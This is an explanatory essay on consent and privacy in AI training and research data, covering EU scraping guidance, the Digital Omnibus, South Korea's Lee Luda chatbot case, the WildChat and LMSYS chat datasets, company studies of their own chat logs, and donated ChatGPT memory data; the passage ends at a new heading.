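Companies that scrape the web to train generative AI will rarely be able to rely on consent, because they have no contact with the people whose data they collect and usually cannot identify them all. The EDPB also rejects the idea that these people have already agreed, since some don't know that their data are online, and those who posted the data themselves did not accept scraping for a particular purpose by doing so. The absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent either, contrary to what LAION's team argued about websites that allow crawlers.

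Most companies therefore rely on legitimate interest. A company must first name a lawful and specific interest, such as developing a chatbot to assist users. It must then show that it needs the personal data and has no equally effective but less intrusive option, such as narrower collection or synthetic data. Finally, it must weigh its interest against the effects on people and what they could reasonably expect.

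Sensitive data, children's data, indiscriminate collection and the difficulty of removing a person's data from a trained model all count against the company. The EDPB also worries that people will censor themselves if they think a model could identify them from anonymous posts.

What people can reasonably expect depends partly on the website. The EDPB thinks users can reasonably expect AI developers to collect their data if a platform is open to everyone, allows scraping and tells its users so, but not if it blocks scrapers and says that it does not allow AI training. The EDPB adds that informing people is not enough on its own to establish what they expect. Expecting collection is also different from agreeing to it, since a person may assume that companies will scrape their posts and still strongly object.

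A company can strengthen its case for relying on legitimate interest by taking measures beyond what the law requires. It might leave out pages that need a login, let people object before collection begins, or reduce the chance that the model will repeat its training data. A developer that collects public voice recordings for a voice generator and takes no such precautions cannot rely on legitimate interest. A text developer will generally be able to rely on it if it uses only material people have clearly made public, respects copyright objections and adds several safeguards.

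Two of the EDPB's examples show how much the duty to inform depends on the data:

| | Old forum and social media data | Closed group |
|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands or millions | 5,000 |
| Age of the data | Up to 20 years | Up to two years |
| Identification | No direct identifiers | Full names, email addresses and participant IDs |
| Duty to inform | Public notice, with further safeguards | Individual notice to everyone |

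The examples concern notice rather than consent. The company with the closed group could write to all 5,000 people and still lack a legal basis. The draft also creates an awkward incentive, since a company can more easily avoid contacting people if it collects data on more of them and less information about each. The EDPB limits this by warning companies that are not doing research against routinely relying on the exception.

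Companies that scrape widely have the most difficulty with sensitive data, because they cannot know in advance everything they will collect. The EDPB draws on a 2019 judgment on search engines, in which the EU's Court of Justice limited an operator's duties to what its responsibilities, powers and capabilities allow. A developer might benefit from similar reasoning if it collects sensitive data only incidentally, filters them out beforehand, deletes any it finds and stops the model from revealing them. It cannot use this argument if it set out to collect such data.

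*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), from the lawyers' blog Privacy World, credits the EDPB with admitting that developers may not know what data they have collected and cannot easily remove it from a model, but complains that the requirements do not always reflect these limits. That is a fair criticism of the duty to delete, since the EDPB's answer for now is to filter the model's output, which hides the data without removing it. The same difficulty could also be a reason for developers to exclude more data before training.

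### The depression forum under European law

In the United States, probably no one would review consent for the hypothetical study of 10,000 posts from an open depression forum. Under the GDPR, the posts are personal data, because the usernames can identify people, and also health data. Whether a university or a company ran the study, it would therefore have obligations to the people who wrote the posts.

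If a public university builds the classifier as planned and a company trains a commercial chatbot on the same posts, the scraping draft would apply to the chatbot but not to a simple classifier, because it covers generative AI.

| Issue | Public university's classifier | Company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Status as research | Yes, if it meets the six conditions | Doubtful if the work serves only a product and the results stay private |
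| Legal basis | Public-interest task under national law | Legitimate interest, if it passes the balancing test |
| Exception for health data | National research law, or data manifestly made public | Data manifestly made public, or explicit consent |
| Notice to the writers | Individual if practicable, otherwise public | The same, with less room to rely on disproportionate effort |
| Request for deletion | May refuse if deletion would seriously impair the study | No research exception |

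The university cannot rely on legitimate interest for its public tasks, but many European countries authorise their universities to do research in the public interest. The health data are a bigger obstacle. People on an open forum may have expected only fellow sufferers to read their posts, and some will have written about the depression of a relative who had not made it public. When the classifier labels someone as getting worse, that label is also new health information. A national research law would give the university a safer legal ground than the claim that everyone had made their condition public.

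It should then try to tell the writers, perhaps through the forum's messaging system, and put up a public notice for those it cannot reach. It should replace the usernames with codes. It should not publish the posts with the classifier, because their text is searchable. If it does all this, the study can probably go ahead without consent, but the writers would have a better chance of learning about it and objecting than under US rules.

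The company has a weaker case. It chose the forum because of the health data, so it cannot call that data incidental, and the EDPB advises developers to exclude websites that structurally contain sensitive data. The company would have to show that the writers had manifestly made the information public, or get their explicit consent. Describing the chatbot as research would not be enough. South Korea also has a research exception, which came up in the case of the chatbot Lee Luda.

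A company that designed an independent study and published the results could, however, qualify for the research provisions, because eligibility under European law depends on the nature of the project rather than who pays for it.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that would give the GDPR its first definition of scientific research. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) quotes the proposed definition, which covers "any research which can also support innovation, such as technological development and demonstration". The research would have to contribute to knowledge or apply it in a novel way, aim to benefit society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It could also serve a commercial interest.

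This definition includes three of the EDPB's six conditions but omits systematic methods, checkable results and independence. Companies could therefore more easily describe unpublished product development as research. The two members of the European Parliament leading work on the proposal disagree about how broad the definition should be. Aura Salla favours one based on the OECD's account of research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would limit it to autonomous work in the public interest. Some other members want it to state that developing and testing AI can count as research, and some want to exclude such work. Wyber argues that a clear definition is better than leaving regulators and courts to decide each case.

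Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, also supports a definition. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026, the association asks lawmakers to define research by its nature and methods rather than its expected contribution to innovation. It wants the text to include basic and exploratory research and studies that check earlier results, and to require openness, independence and ethical standards. These changes would restore much of what the Commission left out. They would also protect studies that repeat old experiments, which might otherwise not count as novel.

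The Commission's proposal on AI is more contentious. It would state in the GDPR that developers may use personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The member states opposed this in a compromise text in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But their agreed position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October, includes a version of the provision, now called Article 88bis.

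Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus* that the article would allow personal data to be used to develop and operate AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest. Companies already often claim this basis, but its use has been legally disputed. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the Council's position would make data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection. However, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council decided to keep the existing definition of personal data.

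The privacy campaign group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation". It argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would automatically put AI companies' interests above people's rights, even for decades-old chats and posts and for people who were never customers. The Council added references to the right to object and to companies' duty to put legal protections into practice, but noyb points out that both already apply.

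That last objection is convincing, because repeating an existing duty adds no protection. The claim that companies' interests would automatically prevail is less certain. Legitimate interest already includes a balancing test, and Cornelißen's account of the article does not mention removing it. Still, a company could cite a specific provision for AI as evidence that lawmakers had largely settled the balance in its favour. Someone challenging the use of old forum posts would then have a harder case. The company would still need an exception for health data to use posts from the depression forum.

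None of this is law yet. Cornelißen, citing Rudl's outlet netzpolitik.org, expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The Parliament then has to negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission.

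## Lee Luda: a chatbot trained on private messages

In December 2020 the South Korean company ScatterLab released Lee Luda, a chatbot on Facebook Messenger that played a 20-year-old college student. ScatterLab had trained it on private conversations that people had submitted to two of its other apps for relationship advice. These messages were meant for one partner or friend, whereas the people in the OkCupid and Discord datasets had written where strangers could read them. South Korea's data protection law applies to companies and, like the GDPR, makes special provision for research, which ScatterLab later relied on in court.

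### From relationship advice to a chatbot

The two apps, Text At and Science of Love, analysed users' conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular messaging app. ScatterLab trained Luda's language model on about 9.4 billion of these messages from around 600,000 users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The company did not delete or encrypt the names, mobile numbers and addresses in them. It also put about 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a reply database. When someone wrote to Luda, the software picked one of those messages and sent it as Luda's answer.

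Luda's replies were sentences that real women had typed to people they knew. This made the privacy problem worse than it would be with a model that composes its own sentences, which may occasionally repeat something from its training data.

Luda attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. In early January 2021, people complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Kang reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that phone numbers and addresses had also appeared in its chats. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. Four civic groups called for strict punishment on 13 January, according to Choi's *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*. ScatterLab suspended the service.

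By then, some of the messages had been public for more than a year. In October 2019 ScatterLab had posted AI models on GitHub, a site where developers share code, along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The file contained 22 first names and 34 place names, and gave people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. The place names went down to the district and neighbourhood, according to Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Someone who knew the people might recognise them from a first name and a neighbourhood, though a stranger could do little with those details.

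### "New service development"

ScatterLab claimed that users had consented because the privacy policies of the two apps listed "new service development" among the uses of people's data. Park (2021) explains in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* that the company treated logging in as agreement to the policy. The commission rejected this claim because nobody could have foreseen Luda from those words. It also doubted that users had agreed to any new service that might reveal their conversations to other people.

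Park, a lawyer, explains that companies write such vague phrases so that the original consent will cover any new use they later think of for old conversations, since they can hardly go back and ask everyone again. But if people cannot tell from the wording how a company will use their data, the consent may not be valid.

ScatterLab had less excuse than most for not getting specific consent, because it could have asked anyone who still used its apps. People who uploaded chats to Science of Love might well have expected the company to use them to improve the app's advice, which would have been much closer to what they had signed up for than training a chatbot. According to Jeon, Go and Namgung (2022), the Lee Luda case was the first in South Korea to raise the question of whether training AI falls outside the purpose for which a company collected personal data.

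A clearer policy would not have been enough for users under 14, because South Korean law requires a parent or guardian to consent for them. None of the three services checked users' ages, and ScatterLab was accused of collecting data from more than 200,000 children under 14. Age checks usually require a company to collect more information, but an app that asks for people's intimate conversations has a strong reason to use them anyway. Even a good check would have covered only the person who uploaded the chat, so it would have missed a child who had written the other half.

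### Can one person consent for both?

The person who uploaded a conversation had at least chosen to use the app, but the partner or friend on the other side had not and may never have heard of ScatterLab. Rewording the consent form cannot solve this problem, because the other person never sees the form. The problem mostly doesn't arise with logs of people talking to chatbots, since only one party is a person.

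Researchers, too, can overlook the other people in a conversation. *CloneBot* (2021), a paper on predicting how a particular person will reply, used the KakaoTalk history of a team member named Tim, which also contained messages from the people who had written to him. The paper warns about large-scale training on private data but says there is "no issue" with the team using its own chat history.

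There is a reasonable case for letting one participant decide. People often show a friend a message and ask what it means, and few would say they need the sender's permission. US federal law generally lets one person on a call record it without telling the other. If an advice app needed both people's consent, a controlling partner could stop someone from getting help.

These arguments support the advice service much more than the chatbot. A woman who asks an app about her boyfriend's messages is trying to understand her own relationship, whereas Luda's users had no connection to it. Under contextual integrity, someone who sends a private message can expect the recipient to read it and perhaps discuss it with a friend, but not to give it to a company that builds products for strangers.

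One participant in a chat cannot consent for both, because a person's consent gives up only their own protection, and nobody can give up another adult's protection without that adult's authority. A regulator might still allow an advice app to read both sides of a chat, but the app would need a justification other than the second person's consent.

Deleting the data of people who did not consent works badly for conversations, though it could work for other kinds of data. A dialogue model has to learn which reply suits which message, so half a chat is much less useful for training. The remaining half can also reveal what was deleted, as when "I'm so sorry about your diagnosis" discloses the other person's illness.

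Researchers can instead ask both people. *CloneBot* also used Switchboard, a collection of 2,400 telephone conversations among 543 speakers who had volunteered to have their calls recorded for research. A messaging study could send the second person a link and keep only the chats that both people agreed to share. It would collect far fewer than 9.4 billion messages, and couples on bad terms would probably be missing. Their absence would weaken a study of relationships, but a company could build a friendly chatbot without them.

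### The commission's decision

On 28 April 2021 the commission found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. Jo's account divides them between the apps, the chatbot and the GitHub release:

| Where | What ScatterLab did unlawfully |
|---|---|
| Text At and Science of Love | Did not inform people clearly and obtain their consent |
| | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
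| | Used information about people's sex lives without separate consent |
| | Kept the data of people who had closed their accounts |
| | Did not delete or separately store the data of people inactive for over a year |
| Lee Luda | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| | Used KakaoTalk messages beyond the purpose of collection |
| GitHub | Published pseudonymised data containing details that could identify people |

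None of the eight specifically concerns people who had never used the apps but whose messages were in the chats. The decision therefore did the most for people who had some relationship with ScatterLab, and it largely left open the hardest question about conversational data, which is how to protect the other people in the conversation.

The commission ordered corrective measures and a total penalty of 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports that 55.5 million won of this was a surcharge and 47.8 million was an administrative fine. The total was about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users, which seems unlikely to deter a larger company.

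The commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said experts had disagreed over the case and the debate had been more intense than ever before. In his view, the case established that a company may not indiscriminately use data collected for one service in another without clearly telling people and getting their explicit consent.

### The exception for scientific research

South Korea revised its law in 2020 to let organisations use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and records kept in the public interest. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's bilingual text of the *Personal Information Protection Act* (2011) defines scientific research to include technological development and privately funded work. A company can therefore use the exception, and Park thinks it covers the development of new services.

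The exception gives pseudonymisation more legal weight than it has under the GDPR, where it is only a safeguard. Min explains in *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* that in South Korea it is the condition that allows data to be reused without consent.

ScatterLab did not meet that condition for the training data, because it had left names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages. The commission also objected that the company had not pseudonymised the reply database. The commission could reach both conclusions without deciding whether building a commercial chatbot is scientific research.

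The commission treated the GitHub file differently, applying Article 28-2(2), which prohibits anyone who gives pseudonymised information to a third party from including details that could identify a particular person. It accepted that the file was pseudonymised but found that ScatterLab had left in too much identifying detail for public release. On that reasoning, a more carefully edited file might have been lawful even though nobody in it had agreed to its release.

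Park points out that finding and removing every personal detail in free text is very hard in practice, and that companies cannot easily tell how thorough they have to be. He suggests that regulators should not punish a company for missing something unless it acted intentionally or with gross negligence. That would be fair to a developer who overlooks one nickname in a million messages, but it would not have helped ScatterLab with its training data, from which the company had removed nothing.

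### The lawsuit and the new Luda

About 300 people joined a lawsuit against ScatterLab in January 2021. The company planned to destroy Luda's model and reply database once the investigation ended. Kang reports that the plaintiffs feared this would leave them unable to prove what had happened, so they asked for the reply database and the larger collection of messages behind it to be preserved as evidence.

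The plaintiffs won on 12 June 2025 in the Seoul Eastern District Court. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court found no clear, meaningful consent. The court rejected ScatterLab's arguments that its data was sufficiently pseudonymised and that the training was scientific research. It awarded each affected user between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). ScatterLab had appealed by mid-July.

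Each plaintiff's award is hundreds of times the penalty per user, but only people who sue can receive one. Even if all 300 original participants got the maximum, ScatterLab would pay 120 million won, not much more than the commission's penalty. Paying the minimum award to all 600,000 users would take 60 billion won.

Five weeks after that judgment, in a separate case, the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) made it harder for individuals to opt out of the research exception. In 2020, a mobile phone customer had asked the operator to stop pseudonymising their data for research, statistics and archiving. The operator refused, and five customers sued. They won in the Seoul High Court, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling and sent the case back. Lee (2025) writes in *South Korea's top court backs data pseudonymization in national push for AI* that the court regarded pseudonymisation as a legitimate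 way to protect people that also makes data more useful.

The two judgments are compatible, since ScatterLab lost partly because it had not pseudonymised its data properly. But together they leave people with little control over a company that pseudonymises their data properly. It does not need their consent to use the data for genuine research, and they may be unable to object to the pseudonymisation itself. The commission issued revised guidelines on pseudonymised data on 31 March 2026, which Min sees as a test of how far South Korea can extend the use of data while formally keeping its privacy principles.

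ScatterLab relaunched Luda in 2022 with a model that generates replies instead of choosing them from stored messages, which removed the most direct way for one woman's words to reach a stranger. The company also introduced an "AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist", which *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (Oh, 2025) examines as part of the company's response to the controversy. A company's own checklist can catch careless mistakes, but it does not give people any say in how their messages are used.

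### What an ethics board could have asked

The commission published its own self-checklist for AI developers and operators on 31 May 2021, about a month after the decision. It combines legal duties with recommended steps, and companies apply it to themselves. An ethics board could have questioned ScatterLab before training began, when changes would have cost much less:

- Would someone who uploaded a chat to get advice expect strangers to receive lines from it?
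- How will the company reach the other person in each conversation, and what will it do with the chat if that person refuses or never answers?
- How many users are children, and how does the company know?
- Why does the model need real names, phone numbers and addresses?
- Could paid writers produce the replies, so that the chatbot never sends out anyone's private messages?
- Who will read the GitHub sample before its release, and would invented conversations do as well?

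Basic checks could have revealed these problems without any foresight about AI. Searching the reply database for strings of digits would have turned up phone numbers, and a short survey of the apps' users would have shown whether they expected their messages to be used for something like Luda.

It is doubtful that any ethics board had authority to review Lee Luda. In the United States, the Common Rule would not have covered a company that paid for its own work. South Korea's Bioethics and Safety Act requires board approval for some research on existing data. *Clarifying Guidelines for the Use of Medical Data for Research* (2024) describes a conflict between that act, which requires consent and board approval even for the use of anonymised information, and the data protection law, which lets researchers use pseudonymised information without consent. That conflict concerns medical research.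 The most recent official advice to boards, the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *바이오헬스 데이터 이용 연구에 대한 기관위원회 운영 가이드라인* (2025), covers the secondary use of personal data in biohealth studies. Neither document clearly applies to a company that builds a chatbot from people's messages.

This gap looks worse because ScatterLab tried to avoid the need for consent by arguing in court that its training was scientific research, yet the accounts of the commission's decision mention no ethics board. European regulators would at least consider a field's ethical standards when deciding whether a project counts as research. South Korean lawmakers could go further and require outside ethics review, which research usually undergoes, before a company can use the research exception.

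## WildChat and company chat logs: research on conversations with chatbots

Conversations with chatbots rarely include a second person who never agreed to share them, as ScatterLab's data did. But people tell chatbots things they would never post on a forum, and the company running the chatbot keeps a copy. Researchers get these conversations in four main ways. Some offer a free chatbot in exchange for data, and others collect links that users have shared. Companies analyse their own logs, and a few research teams ask people to donate their chat histories.

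### Free access in exchange for data

In April 2023, researchers from Cornell University, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) and other institutions put two chatbots on the website Hugging Face. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, which OpenAI then charged its customers to use. Anyone could use the chatbots for free and without an account, as long as they let the researchers publish their conversations.

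In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe a two-step consent process. The first screen told users that the team might collect their messages, the chatbot's replies and technical details about their device and connection. The team could use this data for research, to improve the service and to develop products. It could also publish the data, share it with third parties and keep it as long as necessary. Users who accepted then saw a pop-up: "By clicking 'OK', I agree that my data may be published or shared." The chatbot opened only after they clicked "OK".

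Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a single consent step for a similar dataset, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. Visitors to their free website had to accept terms of use that allowed the team to release their conversations. The site offered 25 language models, and visitors could compare two of them side by side.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
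| Consent | An agreement, then a pop-up about publication | Terms of use |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Separate IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Personal details | Software removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers from the text | The team tried to remove whole conversations that contained them |
| Offensive or unsafe content | Kept for research | Kept for research |

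WildChat's pop-up is much clearer than the "new service development" clause that ScatterLab relied on, because it states the most important consequence in one sentence. But Zhao and colleagues do not list the risks of publication or a way to withdraw among the agreement's topics. Withdrawal would be difficult anyway, because the team had no user accounts with which to contact people or confirm who had written a conversation.

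AI2's legal team reviewed each release, but the paper mentions no ethics board. The Common Rule doesn't cover most company research, but it could have applied to this project because DARPA, a US defence research agency, helped fund it. A board might well have approved the study, but it could have asked the researchers to let users withdraw.

For some users, free access may have been hard to turn down. About 30% of the users' IP addresses were in Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. *AI Fiction in the Wild*, a 2026 study of the stories people wrote with these chatbots, suggests that some users may have had low incomes or lived in countries that banned ChatGPT. It justifies using the data by citing users' explicit consent, given twice, and the urgent need to understand what people do with chatbots. A free chatbot is a larger inducement for someone who has no other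 options, though that person also gained the most from the exchange.

### What people disclosed in WildChat

In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues examined what people typed after giving this consent. They took 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, at most one per IP address, and searched them for personal details with a commercial Microsoft tool. They also had GPT-4 label sensitive topics. To check the labels, they read 20 conversations for each topic and dropped a topic for which GPT-4 was right less than 70% of the time.

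Over 70% of the queries contained personal details, even though WildChat's makers had tried to remove them. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive subject that the detection tool was not designed to find, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Personal details also appeared in ordinary requests, including 48% of those for translation and 16% of those for code editing.

The 70% figure overstates the problem, because most of the details were names of people and organisations, and many names came from stories and may have been fictional. Email and home addresses were much rarer, but the tool was nearly always right when it flagged one, and many belonged to real people. The team also found a real passport number.

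Some of the details were about people who had never used the chatbot and so had never clicked to give consent. One user pasted in a work message that named a business contact and the price they had agreed. Another asked for help with a recommendation letter that gave a student's university and marks.

Zhao and colleagues wrote that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation to an individual, because they released IP addresses only in coded form and locations no more precise than a state. The passport number alone makes that claim too strong. The coded addresses also let researchers link conversations that may come from the same person, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledged. Someone who mentioned an employer in one chat and an illness in another could be easier to identify from the two together. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) linked conversations this way in a later version of WildChat, although it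 treats the results with caution. *WildVis* (2024) presents a public search tool for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and suggests studying individual users' conversation patterns as one use. In July and August 2024, people at 962 IP addresses used an early version of the tool more than 18,000 times.

These disclosures do not prove that people misunderstood the pop-up. Some may have understood it and felt safe because they had no account. Others may have chosen this chatbot to write erotica or to get around OpenAI's rules without risking a ban, which would make sensitive material more common in WildChat than in other chats. Mireshghallah and colleagues leave open whether users knowingly gave up privacy for access, and say the data cannot show whether people thought they were confiding in a tool, a company or a research team.

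Even someone who reads the whole agreement consents before knowing what they will type. A person might accept publication while planning to ask about a recipe, then ask about a divorce an hour later. WildChat users' two clicks are therefore good evidence that they accepted publication in general, but weak evidence that they wanted to publish a particular secret. Mireshghallah and colleagues recommend software that warns users about personal details before they send a message. A research chatbot could also show people the whole conversation at the end and ask again whether to publish it. Researchers would lose some conversations, probably including many of the most revealing ones, but the initial agreement is the weakest evidence of consent for those.

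Researchers who reuse the data can still limit users' exposure. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) draws on WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and a collection of shared chats, but releases labels and statistics without the original messages. It prints only two excerpts, with identifying details removed.

### Links that people shared

ShareGPT began as a website where people could post their ChatGPT conversations. Zhao and colleagues counted 94,145 conversations in the version they compared with WildChat. Other researchers used ShareGPT data to train Vicuna, an early open chatbot. *Trust No Bot* describes these as conversations that users "opted to share", and later criticises their collection without user consent. Both can be true, because someone who posts a conversation for others to read has not necessarily agreed to let them train a model on it.

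OpenAI added an option to make shared conversations searchable. Users had to select a conversation and tick a box before search engines could list it, according to Search Engine Land. A disclaimer warned that the chat might appear in search results. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had nevertheless indexed more than 4,500 shared conversations, some of them highly personal. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes how a researcher then scraped a much larger set. It included what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements, as well as discussions of confidential contracts and users' relationships.

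OpenAI removed the option. Its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, said it gave people too many chances to share things by accident (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*). Nobody knows how many of the conversations were shared by accident, and some people surely wanted others to read theirs. But the choice was separate, optional and specific to one conversation, which made it more precise than WildChat's. If people misunderstood even that choice, a researcher should not assume that someone who ticks a box understands what they are agreeing to.

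Some copies stayed online after the option was removed. More than 130,000 conversations with Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and other chatbots were readable on the Internet Archive, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*. In July 2026, shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude also appeared in Google's results. Fortune (2026) found that many of the links still worked afterwards, and explained that the share button creates a snapshot intended for one person or a small group. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues' *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* examined nine chatbot services and found that several left shared conversations open to anyone with the address. Six of the nine also sent outside companies data such as conversation addresses, titles or prompts, so an advertising tracker could sometimes read an entire chat.

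*ShareChat* (2025) is a research dataset built from shared links, with more safeguards than ShareGPT. An ethics board approved the collection. Software redacted personal details in several languages, and the team checked the results automatically and by hand. The licence allows only non-commercial research and prohibits attempts to identify anyone. The conversations date from April 2023 to October 2025, and a language-filtered release contains 129,584 of them, including 94,086 from ChatGPT, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026).

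The justification for ShareChat is that users voluntarily created the links with each platform's sharing feature. The Discord team made a similar argument, which has the same weakness. A user who sends a link to a colleague has chosen to share the conversation with that person, even though others can open the link. The safeguards reduce the harm to users who never meant to share more widely, but they do not replace consent. Researchers could at least check each link again before publication and leave out any that the user has since deleted.

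### Companies that study their own users

OpenAI and Anthropic can study far more conversations than any university can, without publishing them. Anthropic does this with Clio, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in 2024 and applied to a million conversations. Clio has a language model summarise each conversation and leave out identifying details. It groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small and describes the rest. Another automated check looks for private information before analysts see the results. The analysts might learn that many people ask for help with web development, without reading the conversations.

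*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, took a similar approach to about 1.1 million conversations sampled at OpenAI. Software removed personal details, then language models sorted the messages by topic and purpose, and nobody on the research team read them. The team left out deleted conversations, users who had said they were under 18, and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their chats. Harvard's ethics board approved the study, whose authors included a Harvard economist. Clio, as company-funded research, did not need such approval under US rules.

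Neither company asked its users specifically about these studies. OpenAI respected the choice users had already made about training, but a person might let a company use their messages to improve its product and still object to economists studying them, or the reverse. Terms of service are also a poor way to tell people about research, as the survey of Twitter users suggested, yet Facebook had relied on its terms for an experiment on its users.

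One argument for company research is how much it can reveal. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. A survey would have depended on what people remembered or were willing to admit. WildChat could not have shown this change either, because its users were unusual. In a sample of 1,000 of its English conversations, 61.9% of opening requests involved creative writing or other writing help. Zheng and colleagues likewise say that most visitors to their own site were hobbyists and researchers.

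Aggregation, the other part of the case, is a serious argument. A person whose chat is only added to a count of coding questions loses very little privacy, whereas anyone can read a WildChat user's exact words. WildChat's users gave clearer consent but accepted much greater exposure. If a company actually restricts a study to automated counts, telling users about it and letting them object seems enough, at least for adults and ordinary topics. Studies of suicidal thoughts or political opinions need more than that, because even a group-level result could lead a company to treat some users differently.

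However, outsiders cannot easily check such results. Zheng and colleagues point out that companies hold back their logs for competitive reasons. Companies also decide which findings to publish, and a study showing growing use is better publicity than one showing growing dependence. Privacy is also a legitimate reason to withhold the logs, since publishing them would expose the people whom aggregation protects.

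Researchers who study private chat logs can use WildChat to test their methods. OpenAI's team tested its classifiers against people's judgments of WildChat conversations, so it didn't have to read its own users' messages. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* mainly analyses logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that cannot be released, but it repeats its analyses on WildChat so that others can examine the method. These tests cannot confirm findings from the private logs. Confirming those would require a company to let independent researchers run their own analyses on its servers and publish the results, even unfavourable ones.

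### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

People may still read users' chats when research on them is automated. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, under the codename Project Lily. Constantin (2026) writes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the contractors do not get usernames but can see a summary above the conversation of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live.

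OpenAI says that its Privacy Filter software removes personal information first. On its page for the software, the company warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Someone who describes a rare illness and a small town may be identifiable even if they give no details that such a filter would detect.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer at first, but pointed to a help page after the article appeared. Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human reviewers, but only for chats from users who have turned on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first.

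European law gives this question more weight than US research rules do. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if a later recipient could not identify them. OpenAI therefore cannot excuse failing to tell users about a contractor on the grounds that the contractor could not identify them.

Human review is useful because automated graders make mistakes, and a person may notice that a reply to someone in distress was cruel or dangerous. The work is also quality control rather than a study for publication, so an ethics board would probably not consider it research. But these reasons don't justify making users find a help page to learn about it. Many people would write differently if a notice beside the text box said that a stranger might read the message, which is a good reason to include one. *How People Use ChatGPT*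 can describe its own methods accurately and still mislead readers about how private ChatGPT is.

### Donated conversations

In data donation, users rather than the company decide whether to share their conversations. Donors to one study of ChatGPT's memory shared conversations they had already had, so they could know more about what they were giving than WildChat's users did when they clicked "OK".

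The study, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* by Abhisek Dash and others, used conversations from 80 ChatGPT users. It examined 2,050 memory entries, the notes that ChatGPT stores about people to personalise later replies. The entries came from 1,058 conversations by 65 of the donors, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026), which gives these results:

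| Finding | Share of memory entries |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT stored the entry without an explicit request | 96% |
| Wording overlapped directly with the user's conversations | 84% |
| Entry included something psychological, such as a belief, desire or emotion | 52% |
| Entry included personal data, as the researchers classified them under the GDPR | 28% |
| Entry included special-category data, such as information about health | 7% |

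One user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That was a reasonable guess, but the user had not said so, and a teacher or parent could have asked the same thing. The high overlap between the entries and users' own words suggests that most entries had some basis in the conversations, but it does not show that they were accurate.

The percentages describe entries, not users, and a few heavy users could have supplied many of the entries. Eighty donors are far too few to represent everyone who uses ChatGPT, and people with the most private histories are probably the least willing to donate. The results do not show that OpenAI broke the law or prevented people from controlling its memory feature. They are useful because outsiders could examine what a company had recorded about particular people without relying on the company's own analysis.

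If the summary that OpenAI's contractors see draws on entries like these, a contractor reviewing a conversation may learn about the user's beliefs or moods even when the conversation mentions neither.

Donation also has a consent problem. If ChatGPT stores nearly all its memories without an explicit request, donors may not know what is in them. Researchers should let donors read the entries and remove any they want to keep private before handing over the file. They should also ask donors to remove other people's messages. This would take time and leave some records incomplete, but it is practical with 80 donors, as it would not be with a million conversations.

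### Does consent survive a change of owner?

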